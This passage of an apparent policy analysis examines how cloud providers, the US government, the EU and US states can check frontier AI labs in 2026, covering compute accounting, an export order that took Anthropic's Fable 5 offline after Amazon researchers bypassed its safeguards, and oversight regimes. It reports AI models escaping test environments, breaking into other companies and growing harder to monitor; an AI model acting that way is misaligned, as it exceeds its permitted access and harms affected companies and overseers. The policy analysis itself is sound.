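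Lenders have also taken on part of the risk. Forkast describes $71 billion of borrowing by companies that Apollo and Blackstone set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the value behind roughly $30 billion of that debt, so investors who bought it rely more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's. The lenders have no evident say over how Anthropic trains its models, but they have a strong interest in Anthropic continuing to pay for its leases.

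### A lab with the same owner as its cloud

Google DeepMind gets its computing power from its parent company, Alphabet, which owns the lab, the TPU designs and the cloud. Alphabet's executives decide how many chips go to training Gemini, to Google's other products and to paying customers. No cloud contract limits how they can reassign DeepMind's capacity, and DeepMind could not simply take its budget to Amazon if they gave it fewer chips.

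Some of those paying customers compete with DeepMind. In its prospectus, quoted by Financial Express, Anthropic told investors that it competes for compute with companies that develop "their own competitive AI models". In a shortage, Google has to choose between supplying TPUs to Anthropic, which brings in rent and supports the value of its shares, and keeping them for Gemini. The contract commits Google to supply the capacity it has already promised, but Google can allocate the rest as it chooses.

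### What a provider can see

Several researchers have proposed giving cloud companies a public role. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers should act as intermediaries between labs and regulators, much as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. They propose four functions:

- Securing infrastructure, so that thieves can't steal a model's trained parameters.
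- Keeping records of which customers use how much computing power.
- Verifying who the customers are and, as far as possible, what they are doing.
- Enforcing rules by limiting or refusing service to a customer who breaks them.

A provider already has much of the information it would need for the records. It knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer reserved and for how long. It can measure the power that the servers draw and the traffic between them. From these it can estimate the total number of operations in a training run:

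$$C = N \times t \times p \times u,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ the time in seconds, $p$ each chip's maximum speed and $u$ the share of that speed it actually reaches. Take 30,000 H100s that run for 100 days. Each can do about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations a second, and 40% of maximum speed is a reasonable figure for a large run. The total is about $1.03 \times 10^{26}$ operations, just above the $10^{26}$ at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model. The provider knows $N$ and $t$ almost exactly, at 72 million chip-hours, but has to estimate $u$. If the chips reached only 30%, the total would be $7.7 \times 10^{25}$, below the threshold.

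Heim and colleagues think providers could also distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. Pretraining typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange data in a regular rhythm. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips, and its load rises and falls with users' working hours. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because it includes a lot of inference, with the model producing many answers so that the lab can reward the good ones. Labs have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning since the proposal appeared in 2024, so the two are probably harder to distinguish now.

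Cloud providers can tell little about the purpose or safety of a run. Without access to the customer's code and data, they can't tell what data the lab used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that labs will eventually be able to prove these facts through "confidential computing", in which protected hardware verifies facts about a program without revealing the program itself, but they say it needs more research.

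These limits affect how well cloud companies could check the promises that labs made in 2026. A cloud company with the right records could probably confirm that Anthropic started no large pretraining run before January. It could do little to check Anthropic's 14-day wait, which depends on what each job is for. Anthropic also spreads its work over many providers, so each would see only part of that work and somebody would have to combine their records.

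Google would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be inspecting both Anthropic, a competitor, and DeepMind, its own lab. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal computing too, so that a lab like DeepMind isn't exempt because it doesn't count as a customer. They expect little harm to competition because the measures would apply only to very large workloads. That seems right for small AI companies, which would fall below any sensible threshold, but Anthropic would have to let its competitors keep detailed records of when it trains and on how many chips, unless an independent body held the records.

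### What the law requires of providers

American law came closest to the proposal with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a very capable model that could be used for cyberattacks. Commerce published a draft rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule.

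A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a frontier model and to be able to shut down those customers' servers promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Cloud companies' current legal duties mostly serve purposes other than AI safety. The companies must obey sanctions, protect personal data under European law and, in the US, report child sexual abuse material when they find it. The export rule of November 2026 is more closely related to AI training, but it aims to keep computing power from Chinese companies. None of these rules appears to require a cloud company to check whether an American lab's training run is safe, or to stop one that isn't.

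### Whether a provider has stopped or slowed a lab

No cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab, but providers have cut off other customers and can do so quickly. In January 2021 Amazon took the social network Parler offline with little more than a day's notice, over posts that encouraged violence. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, so a provider can sometimes confirm a forbidden use from ordinary records once someone else has raised a suspicion.

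Cutting off a frontier lab would cost a provider far more than cutting off Parler did. A worried provider could instead alert a higher authority, as Amazon did when it warned US officials about Anthropic's Fable 5. Even a provider that meant to act responsibly would make the decision to cut off a lab under private terms. Marciniak argues that such private power is most dangerous when the service is hard to replace, the provider's reasoning is hidden and nobody can review the decision.

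Slowing a lab is easier, and may happen unintentionally. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI employees complained that Microsoft did not supply enough computing power. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive provider, so a shortage at Microsoft limited what OpenAI could train. There is no sign that Microsoft held back chips to influence a safety decision, and it had many other customers.

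OpenAI now rents from Amazon, Oracle and others, so a shortage at one company would do less damage. Anthropic has gone further by writing software that distributes its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. It has also begun leasing chips directly, with outside partners supplying only the building, electricity and day-to-day operation. Cloud companies neither own nor run these servers, so they can't switch them off.

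Using several clouds has weakened each provider's leverage, though less than the number of contracts suggests. By Tom's Hardware's figures, about half of the money in Anthropic's named deals is for Google's TPUs, including those it leases from Broadcom. Replacement capacity is also scarce and expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. This spending helped turn a quarterly operating profit into a loss of $567 million. A lab that lost a major provider would have to buy short-term compute too, and because three companies control so much of the cloud business, it would probably end up renting from another of its competitors.

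## What can the US government stop, and under what law?

No federal statute lets an agency stop a company from training or releasing an AI model on the grounds that the model is dangerous. But in June 2026 the government used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours. Usually, frontier labs do what the government wants when it asks.

From weakest to strongest, the government used five instruments on the labs in 2026:

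| Instrument | Main case in 2026 | If the lab refuses | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private request | Access to Mythos; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | No legal penalty | Who gets a model |
| Voluntary testing | Executive order of 2 June | No legal penalty | When partners and the public get a model |
| Signed accord | White House Accord of 29 September | No legal penalty | Internal controls, including during training |
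| Investigation | Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Courts can enforce demands for documents | Business practices, and a model only after a settlement or ruling |
| Export order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Criminal and civil penalties | Access, including by the lab's foreign staff |

### Requests

When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, it gave the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, began with 12 American companies and grew by about 40 after Anthropic consulted US security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it.

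Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Officials asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, apparently the same one, and a source close to Anthropic said the lab did so quickly. Losing one user did Anthropic little harm, and it had good reason to keep the agencies' trust.

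On 26 June, OpenAI agreed to a larger government request, which was to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement a "short-term step". The export order against Anthropic was then two weeks old, so OpenAI had just seen what could follow a refusal. This makes its agreement weak evidence of what a request can achieve without a threat.

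Presidents can also pressure a lab's suppliers. On 17 November, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither man had legal power over the appointment. The directors also had their own reason to reinstate Huang, because Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he resigned.

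### Testing before release

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled a signing event in May because he feared an earlier draft would hold back American companies competing with China. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the signed order allows 30 days.

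Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A lab may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the lab and the government choose together. If those partners then have the model to themselves for a while, the public may wait more than 30 days.

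Under Section 3(c) of the order, the review cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review would be truly voluntary as an open question. The administration finished the detailed framework in August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

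A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the review framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, which a small developer needs to know to plan a release.

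CAISI, the government's best-known AI tester, has only a supporting role in this process and can't block a model. It is part of the Commerce Department, which the order lists among the bodies to consult. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows.

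Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries an Associated Press report, describes a weak institution. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. The center has stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

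### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

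The Accord is voluntary, and the government appoints no auditor and sets no common method. Independent board committees would also be weaker at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg could use his majority of the votes to replace committee members who displeased him. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

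Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said the group agreed at its first meeting, in mid-October, on a path for implementing the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group must report to Trump within 120 days, or by around February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter includes whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. For now, the Force can only recommend such a requirement.

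Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet. These dates make the Accord easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, though not whether the auditor saw anything important.

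### Investigations

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers, and ask a court to enforce the demand. To stop a practice, it needs a settlement, a ruling in its own administrative process or a court order, and a company that fights can delay any of these for years.

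The FTC can nonetheless make a company delete a trained model. In 2021 it used the ban on unfair and deceptive practices against the photo app Everalbum, which had to delete facial-recognition models built from the pictures of users it had misled. A lab that publishes a safety promise and secretly breaks it might also be deceiving its customers, so the FTC could enforce promises made in a voluntary framework or the Accord. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is fairly hard for a rule about training that most of them have never read.

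FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is investigating the same companies the Force is negotiating with.

Criminal law is hard to apply to the 2026 break-ins by labs' own models. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack computers, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and the labs described these incidents as accidents.

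Congress can investigate too. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that the party's oversight plans include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena executives and embarrass them in public, but they can't order a lab to withdraw a model.

### How an export order took two models offline

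On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

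Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

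Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

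The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to avoid the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

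In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling every lab's products over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with their findings.

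Anthropic later tested the claim on its own older models and on some from competitors. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, Amazon's report did not show that Fable 5 had given anyone a new ability to attack. But officials may have worried that the safeguards had other holes, since finding one is some evidence of more, and the model beneath Fable 5 was far better at hacking than its competitors. The administration official who told Axios that other labs' models posed no comparable threat seems to have reasoned this way.

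On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic could therefore make the fix officials had demanded, but it took about two weeks instead of 90 minutes. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. This makes it harder to argue that the old safeguards justified a shutdown, but only Anthropic's account of the tests is public.

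Anthropic also agreed to give the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, to report significant bypasses quickly and to set aside computing power for government testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents the end of the controls as a result of these commitments. Some of them continued work already under way, so not all of that work resulted from the order.

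### Amazon's part

Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, but a conversation between Jassy and Bessent did more to stop a release than Amazon's shares or cloud contract could. It is unclear whether Jassy wanted to stop it. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

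The government might have acted without Jassy's warning, which probably affected the timing more than the decision. According to the Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because the growing Glasswing list had damaged its trust in Anthropic. But the warning gave officials a specific finding from a company they couldn't easily dismiss as a hostile competitor, because it stood to lose money if Anthropic did.

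### The legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

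Both provisions assume that someone is exporting a controlled item. Lawyers doubted that Fable 5 was controlled and that anyone was exporting it. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another product, and Lutnick's letter did not name a product for which Fable 5 was necessary.

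It is also unclear whether anything left the country. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay in the data centre and only an answer comes back. The November 2026 rule on renting out chips faces the same objection. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the bureau's authority, was still before Congress.

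The order's geographical reach was new too. Section 744.22 concerns named countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreign persons worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis "without precedent". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan also note a possible free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

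Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, soon raised some of these arguments in a suit to annul the order, claiming among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Such suits are hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff has to show that the agency acted outside the law altogether or violated the Constitution.

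The suit was still pending when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, so there was nothing left for an injunction to stop. American courts usually dismiss such cases unless the government seems likely to repeat its action, so they might never rule on whether this order was lawful. Anthropic had complied within hours because violators of the Act can face large fines and up to 20 years in prison. An order with a weak legal basis can still work if the company can't risk disobeying it while a court decides.

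### Whether labs now need permission

After the order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the United States had "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic's two models did need a licence for nearly three weeks, because the letter required one. The requirements for other labs are less clear. An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government before release. Two weeks later, OpenAI let the government see its list of first customers.

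The administration's formal position is the opposite, and section 3(c) of the June order is the best evidence for it. But section 3(c) limits only the voluntary review. A clause in section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so Commerce was still free to send Lutnick's letter ten days later.

Later events fit the denial somewhat better. OpenAI released Astra in September after judging its own safeguards sufficient, and Anthropic released newer versions of Fable and Mythos in November. There is no public sign that either company needed the government's approval for these releases, or that Commerce has sent a second such letter. But the labs may have settled any objections privately, and the framework that would show what they had to do was secret.

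What happened to Anthropic also fell short of licensing. A company that applies for a licence normally knows the standard and can rely on the answer. Anthropic told the government about Fable 5 in advance, heard no objection and lost the product three days after launch. It bore most of the burden of a review without getting any of the protection. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a transparent and fair process, so it objects more to the method than to the power itself.

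Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure about Astra in August is some evidence against this, at least for a lab that expects officials to find out anyway. The damage abroad may last longer. Nolan reports that French and British politicians responded by calling for AI that no foreign government could switch off. If other countries build or buy alternatives, a later American export order will affect them less.

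A bill in Congress would replace this uncertainty with a legal power to block releases. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

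If Congress doesn't pass the bill before January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 senators, so a mandatory review would need some Republican votes even if Trump supported it. If he vetoed it, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

### Training

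None of these instruments has stopped a training run at an American lab. Chip export controls restrict training abroad, and the June review concerns when a lab hands a finished or nearly finished model to others. The Accord covers monitoring during training, but a lab can ignore it without breaking the law.

The government had slightly more power under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require labs to get permission before starting a run, and Trump later revoked it.

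An export order that formally restricts only who can see a model could still slow its development, because labs employ many foreign researchers. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos 5 for two weeks. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, labs could need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems, even inside the United States. If Commerce applied the same reasoning to a model still in training, a lab might have to take its foreign researchers off the project or wait for a licence.

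Some Democrats want the law to cover AI development explicitly. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would give officials their first legal means of seeing how a lab uses a model internally, but the bill as described would not let them stop the work.

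## What can the EU, US states and other governments require?

The European Union's AI Act lets officials tell a company to withdraw an AI model because it is dangerous, and fine the company if it refuses. The US government lacks this legal power. EU officials had not used it by early December 2026.

### Duties under the AI Act

The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can generate language and took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A training run on 30,000 H100s, as in the example above, would pass the lower threshold in under two and a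 half hours and the higher one in about ten days.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its hardware, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. A voluntary code of practice, which most of these companies have signed, fills in the details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also expects companies to notify it once they know they are developing a systemic-risk model. But labs don't need permission to train or release a model.

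The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to fix a breach or reduce a risk. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability. The Act calls such a measure a "request", but the Commission can fine a company for refusing one.

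EU enforcement is slow, whereas the American export order of June took effect within hours. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the EU's procedural rules, which have been in force since 10 August. They give a company the right to see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings. The company can then challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

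### The first requests

The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies also had to answer, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

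OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

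In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both labs that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far, the Commission has used the mildest of its powers. It has received answers that the labs had not volunteered, but the public hasn't seen them.

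### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face.

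If that argument is right, a lab would have no duty to contain a model until the model escaped. The lab would then be in breach of duties that hadn't applied while it could still have prevented the escape.

Bloomberg's sources suggested a better argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. A lab that already sells such models clearly has duties under the Act, and the exemption is hard to invoke for tests on a model already on sale. The labs can reply that the exemption would mean little if the Commission could treat any badly run test as a failure of risk assessment.

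A court may have to settle this. If the labs win, the Commission will have power over what they release in Europe but very little over training and internal deployment, where the 2026 incidents happened.

### A fine compared with the European market

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of revenue:

$$0.03 \times 365 \approx 11.$$

The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission calculates the ceiling from the preceding financial year, so the maximum fine for a fast-growing lab depends heavily on when the fine is imposed. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed 3% of that, or roughly $138 million. The ceiling for a fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, and 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of that year alone is $489 million.

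Losing the European market would soon cost a lab more than the maximum fine. If the lab earns a share $s$ of its revenue in the EU, its lost revenue would equal the maximum fine after $0.03/s$ years.

| EU share of the lab's revenue | Time until lost revenue equals the maximum fine |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 110 days |
| 20% | About 55 days |
| 30% | About 37 days |

If the EU accounted for 20% of a lab's revenue, a year's exclusion from its market would cost the lab nearly seven times the maximum fine in revenue. The net loss would be smaller while computing power is scarce, because the lab could sell the freed capacity elsewhere. The more lasting damage would come from European businesses moving to a competitor and staying there.

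Removing a model from the EU market would hurt Europe too, because companies that had built it into their work would have to replace it. Bloomberg warned that even a formal probe could escalate tensions with Washington, since Trump accuses the EU of targeting American firms. A lab can also withhold a model before the EU acts. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. The Commission's threat to remove a model is therefore most believable when European customers have a close substitute.

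The Commission can also regulate chatbots under the Digital Services Act. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law, after the service passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to meet extra duties on illegal content and the protection of minors. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, and in July the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million under the same law. These duties apply to what ChatGPT shows its users and don't restrict what OpenAI can train.

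### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the first American statute aimed at frontier labs, in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

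SB 53 makes a lab's safety framework binding but lets the lab decide what goes in it. A lab that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law permits changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

SB 53 also requires labs to report critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The definition doesn't clearly cover a model that hacks another company without hurting anyone. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly protect them if they talk to a private evaluator such as METR.

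New York's legislature at first went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

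| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
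| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic earned an average of $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so a state penalty of that size won't deter a large lab by itself. The publication duties probably matter more, because they give journalists, investors and other regulators a written promise to compare with what the lab did.

Two more California bills concern the certifiers and auditors who check AI labs. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. A certifier that depends on labs for business has a reason to be lenient, and auditors can face a similar conflict. The 2025 text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with the state and limited their ties to the companies they audit.

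### Attempts to override the states

Congress could override all of these laws, and measures in other states, such as Illinois's SB 315. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so labs have to obey these laws unless a court or Congress sets them aside.

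In autumn 2025, AI safety advocates debated whether to support broad federal pre-emption (the overriding of state law) in return for federal rules on frontier models. Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, two writers on AI policy, wanted them to do so. Leicht expected worries about children and jobs to draw attention away from frontier safety, leaving its advocates with less bargaining power later. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that pre-emption would probably need 60 Senate votes, and that each exception added to win over Democrats would lose Republican votes. It proposed that Congress instead override state law only on the frontier risks that the new federal rules covered.

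Leicht's forecast looks weaker after a year in which labs' own models broke into other companies. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so Congress is now very unlikely to override state laws without setting federal rules in their place. A narrow deal to replace state laws with federal ones still seems possible, since a lab might prefer one set of federal duties to several state ones.

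### Testing by agreement in Britain

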